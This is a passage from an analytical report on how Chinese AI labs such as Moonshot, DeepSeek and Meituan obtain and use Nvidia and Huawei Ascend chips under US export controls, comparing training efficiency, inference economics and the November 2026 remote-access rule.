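On 22 July 2026, five days after K3's launch, White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted chips. He wrote on X that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and had used GB300s in Thailand, possibly for training, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). He also accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers, in this case those of Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation.

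Ferreira's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (2026) connects the chips directly to K3 in its headline, whereas Kratsios had said only that Moonshot might have used them for training. Like the Blackwell claim about DeepSeek, this remains an allegation.

Given K3's size, Moonshot probably used more computing power to train it than to train K2, but not necessarily Blackwell chips. Pre-training K3 on 30 trillion tokens, a typical amount for a model of this kind, would take about nine months on 2,048 H800s, or about three months on three times as many.

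In November Bloomberg reported on financing documents for a later deal (Stan 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). According to the documents, Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300, another Blackwell chip, in the western Chinese city of Qingyang for 432 million yuan, or about $2 million per server. Bloomberg estimated that this price was roughly four and a half times the going rate in the US. The servers' owner, whose website describes it as a drone distributor, had used the servers and the Moonshot contract as security for a bank loan.

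Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the owner. The records no longer mentioned Moonshot after Bloomberg asked for comment, and Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained a US export licence. The deal came after K3's release, so the documents are not evidence about K3's training even if they are accurate. With the usual eight chips per server, Moonshot would have rented 256 B300s. Their combined peak speed at 16 bits is about the same as that of 580 H800s. That much compute is useful for post-training or inference but small for pre-training a model of K3's size.

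### MiniMax, Tencent and ByteDance

The Shanghai start-up MiniMax has named Nvidia chips in two technical reports. It trained MiniMax-01, a 456-billion-parameter model released in January 2025, on a cluster that varied between 1,500 and 2,500 H800s. For the reasoning model M1, released in June 2025, MiniMax reported that reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800s, which cost about $535,000 to rent. That is roughly 260,000 GPU-hours, well above the 147,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1. The two reports don't cover the chips used for MiniMax's later models.

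The most useful evidence on Tencent comes from its president, Martin Lau, who told investors on an earnings call in November 2023 that the company had been the first to order H800s and had enough for at least a couple more generations of its Hunyuan models. In May 2025, he said Tencent's stock of high-end chips would still last for a few more generations. Tencent therefore very probably trained several Hunyuan models on these chips, but Lau's statements do not identify which chips were used for any particular model.

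ByteDance's engineers have described training systems, though not the training of Doubao itself. In a 2024 paper on MegaScale, they reported training a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 Nvidia GPUs at 55% model FLOPs utilization. ByteDance's largest training cluster then had more than 10,000 chips from the A100's generation, and the company was building others with Hopper chips. In a later paper, the engineers reported testing a version of MegaScale for mixture-of-experts models on 1,440 Hopper chips. ByteDance would have little reason to develop such software unless it trained important models on Nvidia hardware. The known exception is its open Seed-OSS series, which was pre-trained on Chinese chips.

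### Buying Nvidia chips lawfully

Chips bought before the restrictions lose little speed with age, but their number is fixed, and labs also need them for experiments and inference. Old stocks therefore become less useful as models grow. For example, pre-training K3 on 30 trillion tokens would take about six times as much computation as pre-training K2.

The US allows licensed H200 sales to China but limits total shipments to half the volume sold to American customers. Chinese regulators can still discourage or block purchases, so a US licence is not evidence that any chips arrived.

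The H200 has more memory and faster links than the H800, so a lab could train large models on it with fewer of the compromises DeepSeek made on the H800. The B300, a Blackwell chip, has more than twice the H200's peak 16-bit speed, which helps explain why labs looked for Blackwell chips abroad even after the US agreed to license the H200.

Some restricted chips have reached China illegally. In October 2025 a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export. The US Justice Department said the scheme had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. These chips are suitable for training large models, but the case does not connect them to a particular lab's training run.

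### Renting computing abroad

US rules long restricted selling advanced chips to Chinese companies more tightly than renting computing power to them. A data-centre operator from another country could buy the chips, install them in a country such as Malaysia, and rent them to a Chinese lab, which used them over the internet. Because the chips stayed outside China, the lab had to send its training data abroad or prepare it there.

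The most direct evidence that ByteDance and Alibaba trained models on Nvidia chips abroad is a Financial Times report from November 2025. Citing two people with direct knowledge, the newspaper reported that both companies were training their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia. The practice had grown since the US halted H20 sales that April. The report did not match models to clusters, so it is unclear how much of any Doubao or Qwen model the companies trained abroad.

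The New York Times later reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This supports the view that Alibaba used Nvidia chips abroad, but Alibaba could have used them for inference as well as training. Its move to T-Head chips for the next Qwen model could reduce its need for rented chips.

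Moonshot also needed computing for inference. Within days of launching K3, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because it could not meet demand, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). In early November it was looking for Nvidia chips at European cloud companies, which US law did not then bar from selling computing to Chinese customers, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026). Moonshot mainly wanted capacity for inference but also asked about training clusters, according to *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* (Tom's Hardware). Renting a cluster abroad is therefore not by itself evidence that a lab trains models there.

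### The rule of 19 November 2026

Less than two weeks later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule on remote access, which is meant to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get around the limits on shipping chips to China (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, explains when the rule requires a licence. A company needs one to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that already has the chips can also need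 a licence if it starts serving such customers above the threshold.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. For most chips, this is the peak speed in TFLOPS multiplied by the number of bits in the format. An H800 has a peak of about 990 TFLOPS at 16 bits, so its TPP is about 15,800. The same calculation for other chips shows how small a cluster reaches the threshold:

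| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | about 5,000 | about 2,400 |
| Nvidia H100, H800 or H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | about 330 |

DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s come to 2.7 times the threshold. At an MFU of 40%, a cluster of H100s just below the threshold could do the computation for K2's pre-training in just under four months. K3's would take almost two years, assuming 30 trillion tokens. The threshold therefore allows experiments, post-training and the training of medium-sized models, but makes pre-training the largest ones impractical.

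Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a large cluster between buildings, because the rule adds together "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work over a network. A lab could rent smaller clusters from unconnected operators and run separate experiments on each. Connecting them to train one model would probably make them count as linked, and the slow connections between them would also delay training.

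Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying buyers with American headquarters.

### What the rule does not cover

The Commerce Department can grant licences, so the rule is not a complete ban. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos, products or advertisements that users see. The rule depends on what the supplier knows, so a Chinese customer using intermediaries could be hard to detect.

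Chinese labs can keep using Nvidia chips they already own in China, and the rule does not affect training on Chinese chips. Earlier rules govern direct sales to China, including sales under the H200 licences.

It is less settled whether labs broke the law when they rented chips abroad before November 2026. In the new rule, the Commerce Department makes assertions about earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access, but Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "contestable", so the rule does not prove that past rentals were illegal.

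### Early effects

Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for access to Blackwell chips in Indonesia the week of the announcement, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. In late November a B300 cost about $7.19 per hour to rent, according to an index cited by The Business Times. At that price, $150 million would pay for about 2,400 chips for a year, far more than the threshold allows without a licence. Data centres in Asia were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, and the index had fallen 7% since the end of October, though the fall may have had other causes.

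Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters story carried by The Business Times. This suggests that Moonshot relies on computing abroad for much of its model development and does not expect to replace it quickly with chips in China.

The same story reports that Zhipu (Z.ai) has already fallen behind schedule with GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that was planned for November. One source blamed the delay partly on American labs' better defences against distillation. Zhipu had hoped to finish training by the end of the year, but the source said the new rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule would be unlikely to delay the launch unless Zhipu was training GLM-5.5 at least partly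 on American chips abroad. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model.

MiniMax said in December that computing power was the main constraint on its M4 model. Chinese labs were already short of chips before November, so the statement is weak evidence about the effect of the rule. Experts interviewed by the news agency AFP expected the restrictions to reduce access to chips in the short term but give China more reason to develop its own, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026). How soon labs can switch to Chinese chips depends partly on how much useful training they can get from each one.

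## How much computing a Chinese chip delivers in training

A lab gets less than a chip's peak speed in training, because the chip also spends time waiting for data and repeating calculations. Its useful speed is the peak multiplied by the MFU. A chip with a peak of 800 TFLOPS and an MFU of 20% delivers 160 useful TFLOPS, less than the 180 delivered by a chip with a peak of 400 TFLOPS and an MFU of 45%.

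The table lists the MFU figures that developers have reported. The last column shows each figure multiplied by a typical 16-bit peak: 320 TFLOPS for the Ascend 910B, 353 for one die of the 910C, 312 for the A100 and 989 for the H800.

| Model | Chip | Number used | Type of run | Reported MFU | Useful TFLOPS per chip or die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra, 135 billion, dense | Ascend 910B | 8,192 | pre-training | just over 50% | about 160 |
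| TeleChat2-115B, dense | Ascend, apparently 910B | 6,144 | pre-training | 34.1% | about 110 |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 718 billion | Ascend, apparently 910B | about 6,000 | pre-training | 30% | about 95 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion, MoE | Ascend 910C | at least 1,000, probably dies | post-training | 34.2% | about 120 |
| Test model, 7 billion, dense | Ascend 910C | 128 dies | 1,000-step test | 48.0% | about 170 |
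| Test model, 505 billion, MoE | Ascend 910C | 768 dies | short speed test | 19.1% | 67 |
| DeepSeek V3, 671 billion, MoE | Nvidia H800 | 2,048 | pre-training, mostly FP8 | 39% to 44% | 385 to 430 |
| ERNIE 4.5, 300 billion, MoE | Nvidia H800 | 2,016 | pre-training, partly FP8 | 47% | about 465 |
| Ling-1T, 1 trillion, MoE | Nvidia Hopper, probably H800 | 2,016 | speed measurement, FP8 | 31.4% | about 310 |
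| MegaScale, 175 billion, dense | Nvidia, probably A100 | 12,288 | large-scale training | 55% | about 170 |

LongCat-2.0 and Xing4 are not in the table because their developers do not appear to have published an MFU.

### Why the percentages are not a ranking

Developers use different peak speeds to calculate model FLOPs utilization (MFU). For one die of the 910C, Rahman's figure comes to 300 TFLOPS, training logs from Huawei's engineers imply 353, and SemiAnalysis's figure comes to about 390. A die that does 67 TFLOPS of useful work has an MFU of 22%, 19% or 17%, depending on which peak speed is used.

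The number format affects MFU even more. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications in FP8 but calculated MFU against the H800's 16-bit peak. Against the FP8 peak, which is twice as high, MFU would fall from 39% to 44% to about half that, 20% to 22%. Neither peak is quite the right denominator, because V3's training used both formats.

The result also depends on how attention is counted. For V3, the simple formula gives 35%. Adding the comparisons between each token and earlier ones raises this to 39%, and adding every possible pair instead raises it to 44%. Pangu Ultra MoE's figure falls from 30% to about 18% with the simple formula.

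The models also differ, since dense ones have no traffic between experts. The two test models in the table ran on the same kind of chip, but the dense one reached two and a half times the MFU of the other.

### The HyperParallel-FSDP test

Both test models come from *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Huawei engineers. It describes the software that China Telecom used to train Xing4 without pipeline stages. With this software, each chip stores only a slice of the parameters and fetches the rest when needed.

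PyTorch's version of this method copies many parameters into one buffer, sends the buffer and copies the parameters out again. Sending fewer messages helps on an ordinary network. Inside a supernode, small messages are already fast, so Huawei's software sends most parameters directly, without copying them. On 16 dies, this and other changes cut the time per training step for a 30-billion-parameter model from 3.72 to 2.61 seconds. The two setups also differed in how early they fetched parameters, so the new method may not account for the whole gain.

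The largest test used 384 Ascend 910C cards, each with two dies, to train a mixture-of-experts model with 505 billion parameters. The cluster processed 421,400 tokens per second. Each die did 67.4 TFLOPS of useful work, for an MFU of 19.1%. Sun and colleagues divided the time per step as follows:

| Activity | Share of step time |
|---|---|
| Calculation | 65.1% |
| Exposed communication | 31.4% |
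| Idle time | 3.5% |

Exposed communication is communication that chips cannot overlap with calculation. Sending tokens to experts took 19.5% of the training step, and communication for the optimizer took 7.8%. Collecting parameter slices, which the new software was mainly designed to speed up, took only 2.9%.

Hiding all the communication would raise the MFU to only about 28%, so the calculations were inefficient as well. One reason is that the chips had little spare memory, so they recomputed the intermediate results of 47 of the 51 layers. This recomputation adds roughly 30% to the arithmetic, but MFU normally excludes it. Fetching data from memory can also slow the calculations. *SLAI T-Rex*, an account of post-training V4-Pro on 910Cs, reports that the main operator for dense matrix multiplication spent 96% of its time loading data and only 53% multiplying.

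The speed measurement covers 21 steps, less than three minutes of training, and has no Nvidia run for comparison. It is good evidence of what the chips can do when everything works, but not of their average speed over a month with faults and restarts.

### LongCat-2.0 and V3 compared

Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek's V3 allow a comparison that does not depend on anyone's MFU. Dividing the operations each model needed by the chip time its developer used gives the useful speed per chip:

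| | LongCat-2.0 | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 48 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 35 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Operations (6 × parameters × tokens) | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip time | 50,000 cards × 35 days, or 42 million hours | 2.66 million hours |
| Useful speed | 67 TFLOPS per card | 343 TFLOPS per H800 |

An H800 training V3 was therefore about five times as fast as one of Meituan's cards.

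The V3 figures are reliable because DeepSeek published the GPU-hours and separately measured a speed that matches them. LongCat's figures are less certain because the 35 days are an estimate, based on Yang's report of a steady speed of more than 1 trillion tokens a day.

The number of cards is uncertain too. GMT8 Press, citing the Chinese outlet Jiemian, puts it between 50,000 and 60,000. With 60,000 cards, the speed per card falls to 56 TFLOPS and the ratio rises to about six. Meituan's model card gives a figure of "millions of accelerator-days", which also implies a lower speed, since 2 million days would mean 58 TFLOPS per card and more days would mean less. A ratio of five is therefore near the low end of the plausible range.

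V3 was also trained in 2024 using 8-bit arithmetic (FP8), which the 910C lacks. FP8 gave DeepSeek an advantage, but it probably does not explain most of the gap. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B in 16 bits, and its published GPU-hours work out to about 340 TFLOPS per H100. However, Llama is a dense model, so it was easier to train efficiently than V3 or LongCat-2.0.

### One die or two

If Meituan's chips were 910Cs, as seems likely, the comparison depends on whether a "card" means a single die or a package of two.

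| | If a card is one die | If a card is a two-die package |
|---|---|---|
| Useful TFLOPS per die | 67 | 33 |
| Useful TFLOPS per package | 133 | 67 |
| Speed of an H800 relative to a package | 2.6 times | 5.1 times |
| MFU, at a peak of 353 TFLOPS per die | 19% | 9% |

Meituan probably counted dies. The resulting 67 TFLOPS is almost the same as the figure from Huawei's 505-billion-parameter test, and Huawei's software counts dies by default. An MFU of 9% would be surprisingly low for a team that had spent three years adapting its software. The match could still be a coincidence, because LongCat-2.0 is a different model and its cluster was far larger.

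### The same run in chips, time and electricity

However Meituan counted its 50,000 cards, together they did as much computing as about 9,700 H800s running at V3's speed. The counting method does affect how many 910C packages a lab would need to buy. The next table estimates what V3's pre-training would take on 910Cs at the speed Meituan achieved.

| | H800 | 910C, if Meituan counted dies | 910C, if Meituan counted packages |
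|---|---|---|---|
| Packages needed to finish in 54 days | 2,048 | about 5,300 | about 10,500 |
| Time on 2,048 packages | 54 days | about 140 days | about 280 days |
| Electricity at 1 kilowatt per package | 2.7 GWh | 6.8 GWh | 13.7 GWh |

The one-kilowatt figure is an illustrative assumption, meant to include each package's share of the server and network. If a 910C drew 1.5 kilowatts instead, its electricity estimates would rise by half, to about 10 or 21 gigawatt-hours. Neither DeepSeek nor Meituan appears to have published how much electricity its run used.

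These estimates are rough for other reasons too. A cluster of 5,300 packages would probably lose less time to communication and faults than Meituan's did, so each chip would deliver more computing. But V3 has fewer active parameters than LongCat-2.0, so its chips would have less arithmetic to do while data moves between them.

A lab can make up for slow chips by buying more of them, as long as they are available and the network can connect them. With a ratio of 2.6, a Chinese lab needs a much larger cluster and pays much more for electricity, but it can still train the same model.

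### Other estimates, and whether the gap is closing

Most of the Ascend figures come from Huawei or its partners. Estimates from outside Huawei are less complete, and none of those below comes from timing the same leading model on large clusters of both makes of chip.

Rahman's 2026 simulator compares systems by peak speed, and it puts 384 Huawei Ascend 910Cs at 91% of the peak of 256 Nvidia H100s. If the 910Cs ran at LongCat's speed, counted in dies, and the H100s ran at V3's, the Huawei system would do only about 58% as much useful work as the Nvidia system. Peak speed therefore makes the Huawei system look considerably closer to Nvidia's than it probably is in training.

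Two measurements from users of the chips point to a similar gap:

- **Ant, 2025.** Ant's cost estimates for Ling-Plus imply about 66 TFLOPS on device A, probably a 910B, and 208 on device D, an H100 or H800. This is a ratio of 3.1, but it assumes that Ant's unnamed cheaper system used device A.
- **The University of Hong Kong and Meituan, 2026.** In tests with a small model, Qi and colleagues found that an Ascend A2, apparently a 910B, trained at about two thirds of the speed of an A100. The H800 has about three times the A100's peak, so the gap to an H800 would be wider.

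Better software has helped labs get more computing from Chinese chips. *SLAI T-Rex* nearly tripled the MFU for V4-Pro, and Sun and colleagues raised it from 35.7% with Megatron to 48.0% for their dense 7-billion-parameter model. But software for Nvidia chips is improving too, and Ant nearly doubled its MFU for Ling-1T.

The useful speed of an Ascend die in pre-training large mixture-of-experts models has not clearly risen. It was apparently about 66 TFLOPS for Ant in early 2025 and 67 for Meituan in 2026, if Meituan counted dies. Keeping that speed on a cluster of 50,000 is still progress, because larger clusters usually lose more time to communication and faults.

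For labs that train in FP8, Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT should narrow the gap with Nvidia's H800, which Chinese labs bought in 2023. It reaches up to 46% of the H800's FP8 peak, compared with about 38% for the 910C, which has to use 16-bit arithmetic. But the gap in peak speed with Nvidia's newer chips has widened. The 950DT has only about a fifth of the FP8 peak of the B200, which American labs can buy now.

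## Why labs run models on Chinese chips but mostly train on Nvidia

Chinese chips are slower than Nvidia's at both training and inference, so speed alone does not explain why labs use them mainly for inference. DeepSeek serves users on the Ascend 950DT even though each chip brings in only a little over a third as much revenue per hour as a rival chip, probably Nvidia's B200. A lab can make up for slow inference by adding more chips, but training on Chinese chips brings problems besides speed.

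### DeepSeek's inference service on Ascend

On 20 October 2026, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software behind its public service, with support for both Nvidia and Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips*, 2026). On 1 December it added the code it uses on Ascend in production and published measurements from its own service. The measurements cover two hours and one model, V4.1-Flash (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026; technology writer 大G看科技, *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通*, 2026).

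Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens of input. Half of users waited no more than 277 milliseconds for the first token, and 90% waited no more than 459. The model generated about 138 tokens per second for each user.

At off-peak prices and an 80% load, each Ascend card brought in 117.9 yuan (about $17.60) per hour, compared with 318.1 yuan for the rival chip, which DeepSeek did not name. In *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, 赵 (2026) inferred that it was a B200 or GB200, because those are the Nvidia chips DeepInfer supports.

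The revenue depends heavily on caching. DeepSeek had already processed 97.2% of the input for earlier requests, so its software could reuse the saved results. DeepSeek charges 1 yuan per million new input tokens and 0.02 yuan per million cached ones. 大G看科技 puts the input speed at about 26,000 tokens per second on Ascend and 78,000 on the Nvidia chip. If those are all new tokens, an Ascend card earns about 94 yuan per hour from processing them. The cached tokens that come with them, about 3.25 billion per hour, add 65 yuan. A service whose users rarely repeat text would lose most of that added income.

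The revenue figures also exclude costs, which DeepSeek did not publish. Based on them, an Ascend card is the better purchase only if owning and running it costs less than 37% as much per hour as it does for the Nvidia chip.

A B200's peak speed is about five times an Ascend 950's, but careful tuning has reduced the difference to about threefold for DeepSeek's sparse-attention operator. When processing prompts, the operator reaches 425 TFLOPS on the Ascend and 1,350 on the B200, 赵 reports. That is 98.5% of the Ascend's peak but only about 60% of the B200's 16-bit peak.

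### How many domestic chips do inference

Nvidia supplied 34% of the AI accelerators sold to Chinese data centres in the first half of 2026 and Huawei supplied 28%, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia's share was about 55% in 2025. 中金在线's *AI芯片行业* (2026) puts Chinese chipmakers' share above 60% and calls inference the main source of demand.

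IDC's figures cover chips for every purpose, so they do not give the domestic share of inference. A rough calculation suggests that most domestic chips are not used to train large models. Huawei, T-Head and Kunlunxin sold about 1.2 million cards in China in 2025. Chi and Xu put total sales in the first half of 2026 at about 2 million, which means at least another 1.2 million domestic cards. The large domestic clusters that Meituan, iFlytek, Baidu, Alibaba and China Telecom have described add up to roughly 140,000 cards, including planned ones. That is about 6% of the 2.4 million sold, and those clusters are not used only for training. Undisclosed clusters would raise the figure, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

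数智前线 learned from a large internet company that had bought chips from Cambricon, another Chinese maker, that it used them for inference, not for training large models. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Nvidia remained dominant in training leading models.

### Faults in a group of 32 cards and a run of 10,000

If each card fails once in five years, a group of 32 cards serving a model has a fault about every 57 days, while a training run on 10,000 cards has one about every 4.4 hours. That failure rate is realistic, since Meta's failures while training Llama 3.1 work out to one per chip every 5.8 years.

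If a lab used all 10,000 cards for inference, it would have just as many faults, but each would do less damage. The cards would form about 312 separate groups of 32, so a fault would take one group out of service and the lab could send that group's users to the others. In training, all 10,000 cards may have to wait. If a repair takes 15 minutes, a fault wastes 8 card-hours in inference and up to 2,500 in training, plus the training work done since the last checkpoint.

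This problem affects every maker's chips. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) describes the chips Google designs and uses to train its Gemini models. For Gemini 2.5, Google connected several groups of 8,960 chips and reached a "goodput" of 93%, so failures and recovery took up about 7% of the time. Google's experience shows that a company can train leading models without Nvidia chips if it has spent years developing its own.

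It is less clear whether Ascend chips fail more often than Nvidia's. The 184 hardware failures during TeleChat2-115B's training work out to about one per chip every 11 years, if the run used 6,144 chips for four months. China Telecom may have counted fewer kinds of fault than Meta, so this figure does not show that either company's chips are more reliable.

If each card failed once every five years, Meituan's 50,000 cards would have had a fault about every 53 minutes. Meituan still finished pre-training LongCat-2.0 in little more than a month, with software that worked around faults and restarted jobs automatically. Frequent faults therefore don't prevent training, but they make it more expensive and require better software. They may also help explain why developers have tried domestic chips on small models for robots, which 数智前线 calls a new testing ground because the models and their datasets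 are smaller.

### A fixed model needs less software

Inference uses only the forward pass of a finished model, so engineers can choose one model, find the operators that take the most time and tune them for one chip. DeepInfer, an extreme case, supported only one version of one model in October. Zhong Xinlong, an AI researcher at the Chinese institute CCID, told Science and Technology Daily (*DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速*, 2026) that relatively fixed weights make inference easier than training to optimize for particular hardware.

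Even so, Ascend users had to spend a long time adapting inference software because developers had tuned most of it for Nvidia's CUDA, according to the industry analyst Liu Dingding in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026). DeepSeek's release should save other companies part of that work. But according to Zhong, it leaves out some components of a full online service, including the distributed cache and the software that balances requests between copies of the model.

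Training also needs operators for the backward pass, and an optimizer and checkpoints that work across thousands of chips. Researchers also keep changing the model's design before the main run starts. On Nvidia chips, they can often test a new form of attention by combining existing operators, but on a Chinese chip they may have to wait for an engineer to write a fast operator first. iFlytek needed three to six months to get each important new algorithm working on Chinese chips.

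The 2026 runs succeeded partly because their developers did this work themselves. They also built on designs that others had already tested, such as DeepSeek's sparse attention. These runs are strong evidence that Ascend chips can train a settled design, but weaker evidence that a lab could use the chips to explore many new designs quickly.

### Errors that last for one answer or a whole run

A calculation error during inference affects one answer because the model's parameters don't change, but an error during training can carry over into every later step.

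Small random errors mostly cancel out. In a run of 100,000 updates, each with an error one ten-thousandth the size of the update, errors in random directions add up to about 3% of one update. If a faulty operator causes errors in the same direction every time, they add up to ten updates in the wrong direction. Engineers therefore worry less about ordinary rounding than about an operator that is always slightly wrong, or a damaged chip that occasionally gives a very wrong result.

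Labs that use established chips also have to deal with numerical error. Google requires its training systems to give exactly repeatable results, partly to detect failures, and *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* calls silent errors in a chip's calculations a critical challenge. Labs that use Nvidia chips have an advantage because many others have already tested the same operators, whereas Meituan had to write and test many of its own. LongCat-2.0's performance suggests that this work was enough, so numerical error adds to the preparation but does not rule out Chinese chips.

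### What a delay costs

A lab can move inference to new chips gradually. It can send 1% of requests to Ascend, compare the answers and speed with Nvidia's, and switch back within minutes if something is wrong. Testing new chips for training takes more time and hardware, because some problems appear only after weeks on thousands of chips.

Moonshot has been releasing a major model about every six months. If a lab on that schedule spent three months moving its training software to Ascend, it would lose half the time between releases. DeepSeek faced a similar choice after it failed to train R2 on Ascend, and it went back to Nvidia.

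数智前线 uses this to explain why Meituan trained such a large model on domestic chips before DeepSeek did. DeepSeek was racing to keep up with the leading models and already had chips and software from Nvidia, while Meituan earns most of its money from other businesses, so it could spend a long time preparing.

Other companies fit this explanation fairly well. Huawei, China Telecom, iFlytek and Meituan have the clearest claims to have pre-trained large models on Chinese chips. Huawei sells the chips, and China Telecom and iFlytek have strong reasons to use domestic technology. Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu depend much more on the reputation of their latest models, and none of them appears to have pre-trained its flagship on Chinese chips. ByteDance's Seed-OSS is a partial exception, but it is a side project compared with the models behind Doubao.

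Using Chinese chips can also save time. Since the US restricted remote access to Nvidia chips in November 2026, waiting for more of them may take a lab longer than adapting its software to Chinese ones. DeepSeek's reported plan to pre-train V5 on Ascend would make sense for this reason, although people in the supply chain described the plan before the rule took effect.

### Using scarce Nvidia chips where they help most

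Suppose a lab has 10,000 Nvidia chips and 30,000 Ascend chips. Suppose also that an Ascend chip is a third as fast as an Nvidia chip at inference, as in DeepSeek's service, and a fifth as fast at training, the ratio between Meituan's cards and DeepSeek's H800s. These ratios come from different generations of chips, so the example is only an illustration. The table gives the lab's capacity as an equivalent number of Nvidia chips.

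| Use of the chips | Inference capacity | Training capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend for inference, Nvidia for training | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Nvidia for inference, Ascend for training | 10,000 | 6,000 |

Both arrangements serve the same number of users, but the first does two thirds more training. The lab should therefore train on Nvidia even though Nvidia chips are better at both jobs. Zhong similarly argues in Science and Technology Daily that if more online services move to domestic chips, labs can use the high-end chips this frees to develop their next models.

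This reason would disappear if Ascend became a third as fast at training too, because both arrangements would then give the same result. It also matters less to a lab with few Nvidia chips, which has to train any large model on something else. iFlytek was in this position because it could not easily buy Nvidia chips. Meituan could still get some, so scarcity does not fully explain why it trained on other chips. Zhipu is a clearer exception, since it is on the Entity List but probably did not pre-train GLM-5 on Ascend, possibly because it could still rent Nvidia chips abroad.

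### Reinforcement learning is partly inference

Most of the reinforcement learning stage of training is inference, because it consists largely of generating answers. For ERNIE 5.0, generating answers took more than 90% of the time in this stage.

A lab can generate answers on one group of devices while it updates the model on another. *TeleChat to Xing4* reports that China Telecom does this for Xing4. If the model changes before a long task is finished, the software keeps the partial answer and continues it with the updated model. It also records which version of the model produced each part, because the update has to account for this.

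Another lab could use the same arrangement to generate answers on Ascend and update the model on Nvidia. If it used 100 Nvidia chips and generation took 90% of their time, it could replace 90 of them with about 270 Ascend chips, each a third as fast. It could then truthfully say that most of the chips it used for reinforcement learning were Chinese, although Nvidia chips calculated every change to the parameters.

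This is harder than ordinary inference. The lab has to send updated parameters to the generating chips repeatedly, and the two makes of chip must compute nearly the same probability for each token the model writes. Otherwise the next update partly reflects rounding differences, a problem similar to the one Zhipu had with inconsistent operators in GLM-5. Labs will probably still move this stage to Chinese chips before they move pre-training, since it uses much of the software they have already written for inference.

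### Government pressure to buy domestic chips

In 2025, Chinese officials put pressure on DeepSeek and on buyers of Nvidia's H20. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that this pressure continued after President Trump agreed to H200 sales, because by then Beijing was promoting domestic chips. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) reports that Chinese companies also need approval to import Nvidia chips that the US allows them to buy. Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators to China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier.

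Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, blames American export controls for the fall in the company's shipments to China, and says it had about 95% of the market there before the controls. The American and Chinese governments have both limited sales since then, so the fall does not show how much each contributed.

Labs have responded in different ways:

- DeepSeek used Ascend mainly for inference after the failure with R2. It now reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to people familiar with the project cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is about 32 times as many as it would need to repeat V4-Pro's pre-training in 12 weeks, so DeepSeek probably intends many of them for inference.
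- Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, while Alibaba offered Qwen3.8 to customers on its own Zhenwu chips.
- SenseTime, a Hong Kong-listed AI company, launched its SenseNova Loop-9B model with support from more than ten Chinese chipmakers on the first day, Chu reported.

Adapting a finished model to domestic chips lets a lab show support for them with relatively little work and without delaying its next model. This may be one reason labs announce such adaptations so often. Pressure to buy Chinese chips helps explain why labs own more of them, but labs with both Chinese and Nvidia chips still had to decide for themselves how to use each, and most kept Nvidia for pre-training.

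### Hardware, software or supply

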